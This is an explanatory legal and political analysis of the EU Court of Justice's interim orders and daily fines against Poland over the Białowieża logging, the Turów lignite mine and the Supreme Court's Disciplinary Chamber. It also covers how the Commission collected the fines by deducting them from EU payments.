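Poland also argued that interim measures have to be provisional and that a fine is irreversible. The Court answered that "provisional" means only that an interim order must not decide the main case in advance. A fine for continuing to log during the lawsuit does not settle whether the logging was legal.

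The ruling surprised some lawyers, including a commentator on Verfassungsblog (2017) who had not been following the case closely. The Court had used a very general phrase in Article 279 to give itself a considerable power. The article sets no formula or ceiling for the fine, and the Court's reasoning would support any measure that makes a state more likely to obey. Poland's reading was closer to the structure of the treaty, in which fines come at the end of a long procedure. But it would have let a government ignore an interim order for years without being fined, and a government that intends to finish the disputed work before the judgment has a strong incentive to do so.

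Before imposing any fine, the Court gave Poland 15 days to report what it had done to comply and to justify any felling it meant to continue. If the Commission was not satisfied, it could return to the Court, where it would have to prove that the logging had continued. Poland would then have to prove that the felling was necessary for public safety, in particular with photographs taken before and after. If Poland failed, it would owe at least 100,000 euros a day, counted from the day it received the November order. A government that argued about the safety exception for 90 days and lost would therefore owe at least nine million euros.

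Poland then stopped the disputed logging, and the Court never imposed the threatened fine. The timing suggests that the threat worked, although the government also had a political reason to change course. In January 2018 it replaced Szyszko, who had been so closely identified with the logging that he represented Poland before the Court himself. The threat also came late to protect the trees, nearly four months after the first order. In April 2018 the Court ruled in the main case that Poland had broken EU law.

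### The Czech Republic sues over the Turów mine

Turów is an open-cast mine in south-western Poland, close to the Czech and German borders. It supplies lignite, or brown coal, to an adjacent power plant. The mine's concession was due to expire on 30 April 2020. A Polish law allowed a single six-year extension without an environmental impact assessment, and the climate minister granted one in March 2020. The Czech government said that the mine was draining groundwater from the Czech side of the border, and that EU law did not allow Poland to skip the assessment.

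The Czech Republic took its complaint to the Commission in September 2020 under Article 259 TFEU, the procedure for suits between member states. In December the Commission issued a reasoned opinion that accepted several of the Czech points, including the one about the missing assessment. The Czech Republic then sued Poland before the Court on 26 February 2021. It was only the ninth time one member state had sued another there, and Słowik (2021), in *Daily penalty payment imposed on Poland for non-compliance with the interim measures*, notes that the Court had never before granted interim measures in such a case.

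On 21 May 2021 the Court's Vice-President, Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, ordered Poland to stop mining immediately, for reasons set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021). The Czechs had an arguable case, because EU law appeared to require an assessment or at least a check on whether one was needed. The matter was urgent because large volumes of water were flowing from Czech into Polish territory, which could threaten nearby residents' drinking water. Poland was building an underground barrier to reduce the effects, but it would not be finished until 2023, and Silva de Lapuerta took its construction as further evidence of the danger.

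Poland argued that halting mining would threaten its electricity supply and jobs. The power plant produced about 7 percent of the country's electricity, and the mine's state-owned operator, PGE, claimed that the plant served 3.7 million homes, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. Poland said that the plant was designed in a way that prevented it from restarting after a complete shutdown, so even a temporary halt to mining would close it permanently. It also said that miners, power workers and subcontractors' employees would lose their jobs.

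Silva de Lapuerta found that Poland had not substantiated its claim about the plant, and that grid operators could make up for the sudden loss of a power station. She treated the lost jobs as essentially a financial loss, which compensation can normally repair, whereas nobody could later undo the harm to people left without drinking water. The Court usually weighs urgency this way, but here it meant that a government had to shut down a major source of power within days, before anyone had decided whether the mining permit was illegal.

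PGE announced the same day that it would not stop mining, and Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki took the same position. The Czechs collected photographs from 30 May and sound recordings from the next two days to show that the mine was still working.

At the end of June Poland asked the Court to cancel the order. It now also argued that an abrupt halt could destabilise the slopes of the pit and cut off heat and drinking water to the Polish areas of Bogatynia and Zgorzelec, and would not help the Czech water supply. Silva de Lapuerta refused the request. She found that Poland was mostly repeating or expanding on what it had said before May, and that it had not backed up the claim about heat and water.

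### Five million euros requested, half a million imposed

On 7 June 2021 the Czech Republic asked the Court to fine Poland five million euros a day. *MRF 2021.197* (University of Copenhagen, 2021) reproduces the resulting order, including the Czech calculation. The Czechs estimated that stopping the mine would cost about three billion euros, or 8.2 million a day over a year, so a daily fine would have to be in the millions to be comparable to the benefit of continuing to mine. Richard Brabec, the Czech environment minister, later described five million as the maximum, according to the Prague Business Journal.

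Poland objected that only the Commission, as guardian of the treaties, could ask for a fine. Silva de Lapuerta rejected this because any party to a case can request measures under Article 279, and a fine is one of them. The result is slightly odd, because a government can ask for a fine to enforce an interim order it has won but must leave that request to the Commission once it has won a final judgment. In this case the Commission supported the Czech request.

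On 20 September 2021 Silva de Lapuerta fined Poland 500,000 euros a day, a tenth of what the Czechs had asked for. She said that their figure did not bind her and that the fine had to suit the circumstances and be proportionate to the breach and to Poland's ability to pay. She also cited the danger to the environment and public health. None of this shows how she arrived at 500,000. Eleven days later, in the case about its judges, Poland complained with some justification about the missing explanation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the Vice-President of the Court*, 2021).

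The fine was high by the standards of ordinary infringement cases. The Commission's formula gives about 271,000 euros a day for Poland, even at its 2026 rates and with the breach at maximum seriousness. However, the fine was only about one sixteenth of the Czech estimate of what it would cost to obey. That estimate came from Poland's opponent, and the Polish state would not have borne all of the cost. But Poland claimed that the halt would permanently destroy the power plant, so its own estimate is unlikely to have been lower.

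Poland refused to stop mining or to pay. On the day of the ruling, it vowed to keep the mine running (Foo and Koper, 2021, *Poland must pay 500,000 euros daily for ignoring EU court ruling*). Morawiecki told journalists that closing Turów would leave millions of Polish families without electricity, according to the broadcaster DW. The government also called the fine disproportionate.

The Commission was confident it would get the money. Virginijus Sinkevičius, the environment commissioner, told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission* that unpaid sums would attract interest and that the Commission would then deduct them from EU payments to Poland. He saw no need to consider other measures at that stage. This dealt with the debt, but the mine the fine was meant to stop kept running.

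### The settlement

The two governments negotiated while the fine grew. The fine would go to the EU budget rather than to the Czech Republic, but it still helped the Czechs in the negotiations. Poland could end it by obeying the order, which it had ruled out, or by persuading the Czech Republic to drop the case. DW reported that Prague saw the ruling as leverage.

Poland and the Czech Republic reached an agreement on 3 February 2022 that allowed the mine to stay open. Poland would pay the Czech Republic 45 million euros, build an underground barrier to prevent water loss and fund local environmental projects, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024). The Court removed the case from its register the next day, and the fine stopped growing.

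The daily fine had run for 137 days, from 20 September to 3 February, which at 500,000 euros a day makes 68.5 million euros. The Czech estimate implies that stopping the mine for those 137 days would have cost about 1.1 billion euros. The fine and the payment to Prague together came to 113.5 million euros, less than the estimated cost of two weeks without mining. Poland paid nothing for its first four months of disobedience, because the May 2021 order included no fine and the fine imposed in September applied only from then on.

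The agreement also spared Poland a judgment that would probably have gone against it. On the day the governments signed, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe published an opinion on the main case, concluding that Poland had broken EU law by extending the permit without an environmental assessment. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The judges never ruled on the question, because the Czechs had withdrawn their case.

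Suits between member states do not depend on whether the Commission is willing to sue, and a government whose citizens may run short of water has a strong reason to bring one. Their weakness is that the government can drop the case once it has what it needs. The Czech Republic obtained money and protection for its water, a reasonable outcome for the people living near the border. But the rule that Poland must assess the environmental impact before it extends a mine also matters to Poles and Germans, who were not parties to the deal.

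### Whether a settlement cancels the fine

Between February and May 2022 the Commission recovered the 68.5 million euros in five deductions from EU money due to Poland. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the fine retroactively, so the Commission had nothing to collect. In May 2022 the Vice-President of the Court refused to cancel the fine, and Poland challenged the deductions before the General Court, the EU's lower court.

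The General Court ruled against Poland on 29 May 2024. It held that the end of the lawsuit stopped the fine from growing but did not cancel what Poland already owed (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty*, 2024). By then Poland had a new government under Donald Tusk, which was friendlier to the EU than the one that had refused to close the mine, but it still appealed (Notes from Poland, 2026).

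In July 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott proposed that the Court uphold Poland's appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *No penalty payment for Poland due to lignite mining in Turów*, 2025). Kokott argued that interim measures exist only to protect the final judgment in the main case. If the parties settle that case, as they are free to do, there will be no final judgment to protect, so every interim measure, including the fine, should lapse retroactively. Collecting the money anyway would turn the fine into a punishment for having disobeyed, and the Court had said in 2017 that these fines were not punishments.

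The Court rejected this view on 22 January 2026, in case C-554/24 P. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026), a judge who has imposed a daily fine can later lift it for the future but cannot cancel it for the past. The parties cannot agree to cancel it for the past either, because the fine serves the general interest in the application of EU law rather than their own benefit.

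The Court also held that the fine remained preventive, even though the Commission was collecting it after the dispute had ended. A daily fine has to influence a government on the day it decides whether to obey, and it can do so only if the government expects to owe the money whatever happens later. If a settlement cancelled the debt, a government could ignore the order, refuse to pay and settle shortly before the final judgment, owing only what it had agreed to in the settlement.

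If a settlement cancelled past fines, the other side would have a reason to help. With 68.5 million euros at stake, Poland could have offered the Czechs an extra 20 million to settle, and both countries would have come out ahead at the expense of the EU budget. Under the Court's rule, past fines remain due after a settlement, so the two sides can't bargain over them. This gives governments less reason to settle eventually than Kokott's approach would have, but more reason to settle early, since each further day adds a fine they cannot get back.

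A harder case would arise if the state ignored an interim order, paid the fine and then won the main case, because it would have been fined for something that turned out to be legal. The Court's reasoning suggests that the state would still owe the money, because the fine enforces the interim order and a judge can lift it only for the future. Many national legal systems take a similar view of people who disobey an injunction. But this approach gives considerable power to a single judge who has found only that the other side's case is arguable.

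### Why one order stopped the logging and the other did not stop the mine

The same party governed Poland during both disputes. Each time, the government first ignored an interim order and said that obeying it would endanger the public, and the other side produced images to show that the work continued. The government gave in when threatened with a fine of 100,000 euros a day in 2017, but in 2021 it accepted a fine of 500,000 euros a day instead of complying.

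The main difference was probably how much Poland had to give up to obey. Under the logging ban, it lost some timber and a disputed method of fighting beetles, but it could still remove trees that really were dangerous. The 757 million euros that Poland demanded as security in 2017 is a poor measure of the ban's cost, because Poland calculated that sum from the compensation due when land stops being forest, and the ban left the forest standing. The Turów order allowed maintenance work, but it required Poland to stop all extraction at a mine that fed a large power plant.

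The two orders also differed in form. In November 2017 Poland knew that any fine would cover every day from then on, and it could still avoid paying by complying at once. In September 2021 the fine began immediately, after the prime minister had publicly ruled out closing the mine, so complying would have meant an embarrassing retreat. An earlier threat might have had more effect, but it is doubtful that half a million euros a day would have closed the mine, however the fine was imposed. In 2021 Poland could also end the dispute by paying its neighbour as part of a deal, an option it had lacked in 2017.

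A higher fine could solve only part of the problem that the Czech calculation points to. A fine of more than 8.2 million euros a day might have made stopping the cheaper option, at least on paper. But the Court must also keep the fine proportionate to the breach and to the state's ability to pay, and a government that expects a blackout, or the loss of a mining region's votes, may not be comparing sums of money at all. In February 2026 the mine and its power plant were still operating and remained a major local employer, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rejects Poland's appeal against €68.5m fine over coal mine* (2026).

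## Poland's Disciplinary Chamber and the fine of one million euros a day

The law that lowered the retirement age of Poland's Supreme Court judges also created a Disciplinary Chamber, which could punish judges throughout the country and suspend them indefinitely. The chamber remained after the Supreme Court judges returned to work in October 2018. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend some of the chamber's powers in April 2020 and most of the rest in July 2021. In October 2021 it fined Poland one million euros a day for disobeying the second order, twice the daily fine Poland was then incurring over the Turów mine.

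### The chamber's powers and its members

The Disciplinary Chamber heard final appeals in disciplinary cases against judges of the ordinary courts, and both the original case and the appeal when the accused was a Supreme Court judge. It also decided disputes about Supreme Court judges' employment and retirement, so a judge removed by the new age limit would have had to challenge the removal before a chamber that the same law had created.

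From February 2020 the chamber also decided whether to lift a judge's immunity. A Polish prosecutor cannot charge a judge with a crime until a disciplinary court agrees. Under the rules quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 14 July 2021* (2021), one member of the chamber decided on the prosecutor's request within 14 days, and three members heard any appeal. If the chamber agreed and the alleged crime was intentional, the judge was automatically suspended, and the chamber had to cut the judge's pay by 25 to 50 percent during the suspension. An accusation could therefore keep a judge out of the courtroom for years before any trial.

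Poland's president appointed the chamber's members on the proposal of the National Council of the Judiciary. Judges had chosen most of the council's members, but the government ended those members' terms early and let politicians choose most of the council instead. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The disciplinary regime for judges in Poland* (2021), the chamber consisted only of judges new to the Supreme Court, paid them very well, and had far more control over its organisation and finances than the other chambers had. Spieker (2022), in *The conflict over the Polish disciplinary regime for judges*, describes the result as a closed system, in which the government controlled both the appointments and the court that would hear complaints about them.

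The law defined the offences loosely. A judge could face discipline for an "obvious and gross" violation of the law, which could include a ruling that the chamber thought was wrong. In September 2018 Igor Tuleya, a criminal judge in Warsaw, asked the Court of Justice whether the new disciplinary system complied with EU law. Two months later a disciplinary officer summoned him to explain the question as a possible "judicial excess", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tuleya v. Poland* (2023). He was not charged. The Court of Justice later declined to answer the question because Tuleya did not need the answer to decide the kidnapping case before him. But it added that the mere prospect of disciplinary proceedings could deter judges from sending it questions, and that national law may not expose them to such proceedings for doing so.

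### The A.K. ruling

The Supreme Court's Labour Chamber had asked a similar question in disputes that did depend on the answer, because the new law reserved them for the Disciplinary Chamber. On 19 November 2019, in a judgment known as *A.K.*, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow a state to reserve cases involving EU law for a court that is not independent. To decide whether a court is independent, a judge must look at how the state created it, its characteristics and how its members got their posts. The court is not independent if these factors together give people legitimate doubts about whether politicians can influence it, even if no single factor would raise such doubts alone.

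The Court of Justice left it to the Labour Chamber to apply this test to the Disciplinary Chamber, because when a national court sends it a question, it interprets EU law and leaves the facts to that court. Under the *A.K.* judgment, if the Disciplinary Chamber failed the test, the primacy of EU law would require the Labour Chamber to ignore the rule reserving the disputes for that chamber, so that an independent court could hear them. On 5 December the Labour Chamber held that the National Council was not independent of politicians and that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court.

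Under this division of labour, Polish judges had to draw the conclusion their government least wanted, and they could be punished for doing so.

### The case of Paweł Juszczyszyn

Paweł Juszczyszyn was the first Polish judge to act on *A.K.*, according to a report by Polish judges and a prosecutor. The European Court of Human Rights recounts the events in *Case of Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022). On 20 November 2019, the day after the ruling, he was hearing an appeal in Olsztyn, in northern Poland, in a debt dispute involving an investment fund. The lower-court judge had got her post through the new National Council. To find out whether that council had been lawfully formed, Juszczyszyn ordered the lower house of parliament to produce the lists of people who had endorsed candidates for the council. Parliament had kept these lists secret even though Poland's highest administrative court had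 ordered their release in June.

The justice minister ended Juszczyszyn's secondment to the appeal court five days later. On 28 November a disciplinary officer charged him with four offences, chiefly for issuing the order. The next day the president of his home court, a member of the new National Council, barred him from hearing cases for a month.

On 23 December a panel of the Disciplinary Chamber lifted Juszczyszyn's suspension. It thought his order plainly unjustified but found no basis in earlier case law for treating a mistaken ruling as an offence against the dignity of a judge's office. The disciplinary officer appealed, and on 4 February 2020 a different panel suspended Juszczyszyn indefinitely and cut his pay by 40 percent. This panel reasoned that only Poland's president could decide who was a judge, so questioning a colleague's appointment meant accusing the president.

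Juszczyszyn then won several cases in ordinary courts, with little effect. In April 2021 a court in Bydgoszcz ordered his employer to let him work while his lawsuit continued. In May another court suspended the effect of the chamber's decision. Małgorzata Manowska, the First President of the Supreme Court, replied that she had no "right, legal possibility or intention" to interfere with the court's decisions. Juszczyszyn won his main lawsuit in December 2021. His court's president had just finished his term, and the vice-president, temporarily in charge, cleared the way for Juszczyszyn to return. The same day, the minister reappointed the old president, who immediately cancelled that decision.

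The Disciplinary Chamber itself lifted the suspension in May 2022, after more than two years. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU and hears complaints against European states, later found that Poland's main aim had been to punish Juszczyszyn and discourage him from checking how other judges got their posts.

### What the law of December 2019 added

A week after the Labour Chamber's ruling, members of parliament from the governing majority introduced a bill that critics called the muzzle law. Parliament passed it eight days later, on 20 December 2019, and it took effect on 14 February 2020.

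The law made "acts calling into question" a judge's appointment a disciplinary offence. This removed the doubt on which the first panel had relied when it let Juszczyszyn return to work. After February 2020, a disciplinary officer no longer had to argue that checking a colleague's appointment offended the dignity of the office.

The law also forbade every court to assess whether a judge's appointment was lawful. Complaints that a judge lacked independence had to go to the Supreme Court's Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber, which the 2017 law had also created and whose members were also chosen through the new National Council. That chamber could not examine the legality of an appointment either, so no court in Poland could rule on a litigant's objection to how the government had chosen a judge.

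The law barred anyone from using the rules on assigning cases and composing panels to argue that a court was improperly composed, and this ban applied even to cases that had ended before the law took effect.

### The first order, and what it left out

The Commission opened a case about Poland's disciplinary system in April 2019 and brought it to the Court in October, as case C-791/19. It did not ask for an interim order until January 2020. On 8 April 2020 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's powers in disciplinary cases against judges.

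The chamber read "disciplinary cases" literally and kept hearing immunity cases, arguing that lifting a judge's immunity was a criminal matter. Spieker calls this reading abusive. In October 2020 a single member lifted the immunity of Beata Morawiec, the president of a judges' association and a critic of the government, and halved her pay, according to PILA's *Suspension of Polish Judge Critical of Judicial Reforms violated ECHR* (2026). A month later the chamber lifted Tuleya's immunity over an alleged leak from a criminal investigation, and he was suspended for more than two years.

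In cases that were clearly disciplinary, the order had some effect, but it did not always help the judge. A disciplinary officer sent Juszczyszyn's main case to the chamber in February 2021, but the chamber did not register it until April 2022 and later blamed the delay on the Court's order. Juszczyszyn remained suspended while he waited, because the order stopped the chamber from hearing new disciplinary cases but did not cancel the chamber's earlier decisions.

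The Commission wrote to Poland in June and October 2020 rather than going back to the Court to ask for a daily fine, as it had in the Białowieża dispute in 2017. In early 2021 López Aguilar (2021), in *Action by the Commission on the rule of law situation in Poland*, asked on behalf of a European Parliament committee when the Commission would seek penalties. Lanotte (2023) notes that the Commission decided to open a new infringement case. This was legally reasonable, because a fine enforces an existing order and Poland could have argued that the April order did not cover immunity. But the Commission could have asked the Court to widen the order as soon as the chamber began to exploit the gap, and its delay later gave Poland an argument against the fine.

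The Court gave its final judgment in C-791/19 on 15 July 2021 and ruled for the Commission on every point. It now applied the *A.K.* test itself and found that the chamber was not independent. It also found that the system allowed officials to punish judges for the content of their rulings and for referring questions to the Court. The Court found, too, that the system did not protect judges' right to a defence or to a decision within a reasonable time. For example, the justice minister could appoint an officer to reopen a case that a court had closed for good, so an acquitted judge could never be sure that the matter was over.

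Poland had pointed out that politicians choose members of judicial councils in other EU countries too. The Court replied that this is acceptable in itself but can become a problem in combination with other circumstances. It also held that a state may not change its laws in a way that reduces its protection of the rule of law. Spieker sees an advantage in this approach, since the Court need not impose one model of judicial appointments on 27 countries and a government cannot defend a takeover of the courts by copying a single foreign rule. He also finds it vague, because it is unclear from what date the Court should measure a reduction and whether a small one counts. These questions make borderline reforms hard to judge, but the Disciplinary Chamber was hardly a borderline case, since its judges were all new, were chosen through a politically controlled council and had power over all other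 judges.

### The second lawsuit and the July order

The Commission's second case began with the muzzle law. The Commission sent its first letter on 29 April 2020 and a reasoned opinion on 30 October. It then extended the case to the chamber's work on immunity, which required another letter and another opinion. It sued on 1 April 2021, in case C-204/21, and immediately asked for an interim order. By then the muzzle law had been in force for 412 days. Spieker finds no excuse for the delay, because the Court has accepted deadlines as short as a week in urgent cases.

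Poland argued that the delay showed the matter could not be urgent. Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, the Court's Vice-President, disagreed. She thought four months was a reasonable time for the Commission to study a law that amended several others, and saw no sign of inactivity afterwards. But she refused to issue the order before hearing from Poland, although the Court had done so in October 2018 for the retired judges. This order took 104 days, compared with 17 for the first interim order in 2018.

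Between February 2020 and mid-March 2021, the chamber received more than 40 requests to lift judges' immunity. One was against the president of the Labour Chamber, which had ruled that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court. The Disciplinary Chamber allowed prosecutions in more than 12 cases, suspending the judges and cutting their pay.

Silva de Lapuerta found that these decisions also put pressure on the judges' colleagues, who were still deciding cases and could see what might happen to them. Stopping new cases against judges would not remove that pressure while those already punished were kept from working, so she ordered Poland to restore their status as well, closing the gap left by the April 2020 order.

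Poland objected that the EU had no power over the organisation of national courts. Silva de Lapuerta gave the same answer Poland had received in the Supreme Court case, that a state must respect EU law when it uses its own powers. Poland also argued that suspending the Disciplinary Chamber would violate the independence of its members, and she replied that they would keep their posts and only stop hearing certain cases. Poland's most serious practical objection was that some judges might escape prosecution because time limits would expire, and that measures protecting victims of rape or domestic violence could lapse. She nevertheless granted everything the Commission had asked for.

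The order of 14 July 2021 contained several obligations. The table lists them alongside what Poland had done by October, according to the later order in which the Court of Justice of the European Union imposed the fine.

| What Poland had to do | What it had done by October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Stop the Disciplinary Chamber's immunity cases | Manowska issued guidelines, but the chamber could still choose to continue pending cases |
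| Suspend the effects of earlier decisions lifting immunity | Poland could name only one case |
| Stop the chamber's cases on Supreme Court judges' employment and retirement | The same guidelines, with the same freedom to continue |
| Suspend the offence of checking another judge's independence | Nothing |
| Suspend the ban on courts checking judges' independence | Nothing |
| Suspend the Extraordinary Review Chamber's exclusive power over complaints about independence | That chamber's president took some measures, but it could still decide pending cases, and other courts still had to send it new ones |
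| Report to the Commission within a month | A letter on 16 August |

Manowska's guidelines dealt mainly with new cases. She left the chamber's members to decide whether to proceed with cases received before 5 August, and several panels went on to hold hearings or give rulings. The guidelines would also expire by 15 November, although the Court's order applied until the final judgment. In its letter of 16 August, the government said it intended to abolish the chamber in its existing form but gave no details.

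The European Commission's *Independence of Polish judges* (2021) reported that Polish officials had opened a disciplinary investigation against a judge for applying the July order. On 7 September the Commission asked the Court for a daily fine. Poland asked the Court to cancel the July order, but Silva de Lapuerta refused on 6 October.

### The order of 27 October 2021

Lars Bay Larsen, who had succeeded Silva de Lapuerta as Vice-President, decided the Commission's request. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden supported it.

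Poland wanted the Grand Chamber to decide, arguing that a single judge should not fine a state, least of all when the state disputed the EU's power to act. Bay Larsen answered that, under the Court's rules, such requests go to the Vice-President, who alone chooses whether to refer them to a larger panel. He saw no need to do so, because he only had to decide whether a fine was necessary to make Poland carry out an existing order, not whether the EU had power over Polish courts. The Grand Chamber had also already ruled, in the Białowieża case, that the Court could impose such fines.

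The reply is sound as a reading of the rules, but it leaves much of Poland's concern unanswered. The Grand Chamber had confirmed the power to fine in a case where it threatened a minimum of 100,000 euros a day. A single judge was about to impose ten times that minimum in a dispute about how a country organises its courts.

The Commission had not proposed a figure, asking only for an amount "likely to encourage" Poland to comply as soon as possible. Poland argued that the request was inadmissible because it could not defend itself against an unknown sum. Bay Larsen replied that no rule requires the Commission to propose an amount, that any proposal would not bind the judge, and that the Commission had not proposed one in the Białowieża case either. He added that Poland could have suggested its own figure as a fallback in case its other arguments failed.

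Those answers explain why the Commission was free to leave the amount open, but not why it did. One possible reason is that its formula for final judgments would have produced little more than a quarter of what the Court imposed, even at the 2026 rates.

To decide whether Poland had complied, Bay Larsen relied largely on what it admitted or did not dispute. Both sides agreed that the chamber's members could decide whether to continue pending cases. Poland conceded that some panels had breached the July order, and did not dispute that it had taken no action on the disciplinary offence or the ban on checking independence. It claimed that most Polish courts were following the order, but offered no evidence that persuaded him.

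Poland's main defence was that its government could do no more. It said the separation of powers bars ministers and parliament from telling a court how to rule, so the state should not have to pay for the decisions of individual judges. The argument was awkward for the Commission, which had brought the case to protect judges from political interference. Bay Larsen replied that all of a state's authorities, including its courts, must obey EU law, and that a state cannot excuse a breach by citing its own legal system.

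Parliament had created the chamber's powers by statute and could suspend them the same way. It had passed a law in November 2018 to reinstate Supreme Court judges, about a month after an interim order.

Poland also pointed out that it had responded similarly to the April 2020 order, and that the Commission had not asked for a fine then. Bay Larsen held that the Commission's restraint in one case did not show that Poland had complied in another, and did not justify a lower fine. This is right in law, since the Commission cannot release a state from a court order by failing to enforce it. But Polish officials might understandably have concluded in 2020 that partial measures would be enough.

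### Whether the Court explained the figure

Bay Larsen set the fine at one million euros a day, running from the day Poland received the order until it complied or the Court gave its final judgment, citing the circumstances of the case and Poland's ability to pay. The most important circumstance was the harm the July order was meant to prevent, which he described as serious and irreparable damage to the EU's legal order, to people's rights under EU law and to the rule of law. He rejected each reason Poland had offered for leniency, including its plan to reform the courts within a year, because the harm would continue in the meantime.

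These reasons support a high fine but do not explain why it should be one million euros rather than 600,000 or three million. Bay Larsen's order gives no figure for Poland's GDP or budget, no score for the seriousness of the breach and no comparison with earlier fines. He cited the Turów order as a precedent but did not respond to Poland's complaint that that order did not explain the amount of its fine.

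Spieker notes that the amounts rose from the forest dispute to the mine dispute and then to the Disciplinary Chamber case, and takes this as a sign that the Court was willing to raise the penalty for each further act of disobedience. That is probably the best available explanation of the figure, although it does not appear in the order.

In the Court's defence, nobody could have calculated how much money would make the government give up its control over judges. A formula might have made the fine look more precise than it was. It would also have let a government work out in advance how much disobedience would cost.

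Still, the Court could have explained more without using a formula. It could have said what share of Poland's budget it considered bearable, or why half a million euros a day would not be enough. It could also have divided the fine among the obligations. As the order stood, Poland would owe the full million euros a day whether it ignored all of them or carried out all but one, so it had no financial reason to comply in part.

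### From the lawsuit to the fine

| Date | Step in case C-204/21 | Days since the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2021 | The Commission sues and asks for an interim order | 0 |
| 14 July 2021 | Interim order | 104 |
| 7 September 2021 | The Commission asks for a daily fine | 159 |
| 6 October 2021 | The Vice-President refuses to cancel the interim order | 188 |
| 27 October 2021 | Fine of one million euros a day | 209 |
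| 5 June 2023 | Final judgment | 795 |

The Commission asked for the fine within eight weeks of the interim order, and the Court took 50 days to decide on it. Most of the delay came earlier. The muzzle law had been in force for 621 days when the fine began, and Poland owed nothing for that period. Agence Europe's *Polish law on independence and private life of judges infringes EU law* reported the final judgment, which the Commission won. The case took three times as long as the Commission's earlier lawsuit over the Supreme Court's retirement age, which took 265 days.

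By the time of the fine, the government also had a ruling from Poland's Constitutional Tribunal that the Court's interim orders on the judiciary exceeded the EU's powers. Sebastian Kaleta, the deputy justice minister, accused the Court of ignoring that tribunal and the Polish constitution, according to Notes from Poland (2021). The Disciplinary Chamber's spokesman said nothing would change until parliament changed the law. *One million euro a day* (2021), by the Polish campaign group Wolne Sądy, noted that Juszczyszyn and Tuleya were still barred from hearing cases that day.

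## Collecting Poland's fine, and what it changed

Poland never paid the fine over its Disciplinary Chamber, but the European Commission collected all of it by deducting 557.7 million euros from EU money due to Poland. While the fine was accruing, the Polish government abolished the chamber but kept much of the rest of the law that the Court of Justice had told it to suspend. The government had several reasons to abolish the chamber, and the fine was probably not the strongest.

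### From a payment request to a deduction

The EU treaties do not explain how to collect a fine for ignoring an interim order. The General Court (2025) held that this is the Commission's job, because the Commission manages the EU budget, and that it must follow the Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU handles its money. The Polish legal scholar Kawczyńska (2024), in *Potrącenie kar pieniężnych związanych z niewykonaniem przez Polskę środków tymczasowych*, obtained the Commission's letters to Poland and describes the procedure:

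1. A Commission official checks that the debt exists, that its amount is fixed and that it is due. The Commission then asks the state to pay within 45 days.
2. If the state does not pay, the Commission's accounting officer sends a formal notice, which demands the money with interest within another 15 days.
3. If the money still does not arrive, the accounting officer chooses a payment that the EU owes the state, gives ten days' notice and deducts the debt and the interest from it.

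The state can comment before the deduction but cannot block it. The deduction legally counts as payment, so it settles the debt even if the government insists it owes nothing.

The Commission first requested payment in January 2022, according to Murray's *EU sends formal request to Poland for payment*. The request covered 3 November to 10 January, which is 69 days, or 69 million euros. Poland did not pay, and the Commission sent its first deduction letter on 24 March. Kawczyńska's list of deductions includes 69,066,164.38 euros from a programme for business research. The extra 66,164.38 euros is exactly ten days' interest on 69 million at 3.5 percent a year, the rate the Commission charged.

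The Commission repeated these steps for each new month or two of the fine. It sent 11 deduction letters in all, the last in August 2023, and took the money from five kinds of EU funding.

| EU money due to Poland | Amount deducted (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Farm payments | 197.1 |
| Business research and innovation | 162.4 |
| Jobs, education and training | 106.1 |
| Infrastructure and environment | 59.1 |
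| Digital networks and services | 33.0 |
| Total | 557.7 |

Farm money is convenient for deducting fines because the EU pays it every month. Kawczyńska found that in 1994 the Commission's internal rules already recommended deducting unpaid fines from farm advances. The Commission had also offset other debts between the EU and its members. In 2011, the General Court rejected all the Czech Republic's arguments against a deduction from its social funding. But the Commission had never collected a Court fine from a member state this way until the Turów deductions began in February 2022.

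By refusing to pay, Poland delayed each instalment by about 70 days. This cost it 1.2 million euros in interest over the whole period, which was only about 0.2 percent of the fine, so the refusal made almost no difference to what Poland lost. The Commission did not need the help of any Polish official, court or bank to collect the fine.

### Who bore the cost

When the Commission deducts a fine from farm payments, Polish farmers are still entitled to the money. An EU source told Murray that the Polish government remained "fully obliged" to pay the recipients and would have to use its own treasury. Polish taxpayers in general therefore pay for the dispute over judges, rather than farmers and researchers.

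Offset also makes the fine less visible. A government that pays a fine has to find the money and authorise the transfer, and its opponents can attack it for doing so. Ministers never have to make that decision when the fine is offset. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained to Murray that the Polish government was telling voters it was standing up for Poland by not paying, while the country was losing the money anyway. Freund also warned that schools, hospitals and nursing homes would go without new investment. If Poland fully compensates the recipients of the cancelled EU payments, such losses come from a tighter national budget, so voters would find it hard to trace any one of them to the fine.

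A fine of a million euros a day comes to 365 million a year, equal to about 2 percent of the 18 billion euros that Murray says Poland received from the EU budget in 2020. The Polish central government planned to spend a little over 500 billion zloty in 2022, or about 110 billion euros, and the fine was about a third of one percent of that. A finance minister would notice the expense, but it would not force the government to close a ministry or raise a tax.

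The politicians who had created the chamber did not pay either. Adam Szłapka, the Europe minister in the next government, said that each of the 233 members of parliament from the Law and Justice party (PiS) who had voted for it was responsible for about two million euros, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to appeal EU court ruling on €320M fine* (2025). This was political criticism, since EU law imposes fines on the state and leaves it to voters to hold the politicians to account.

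### The total bill

The fine started on 3 November 2021, when Poland received the Court's order. The Court halved it from 21 April 2023, and it stopped when the Court gave its final judgment on 5 June.

| Period | Days | Daily fine (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 to 20 April 2023 | 534 | 1,000,000 | 534,000,000 |
| 21 April to 4 June 2023 | 45 | 500,000 | 22,500,000 |
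| Whole period | 579 | | 556,500,000 |

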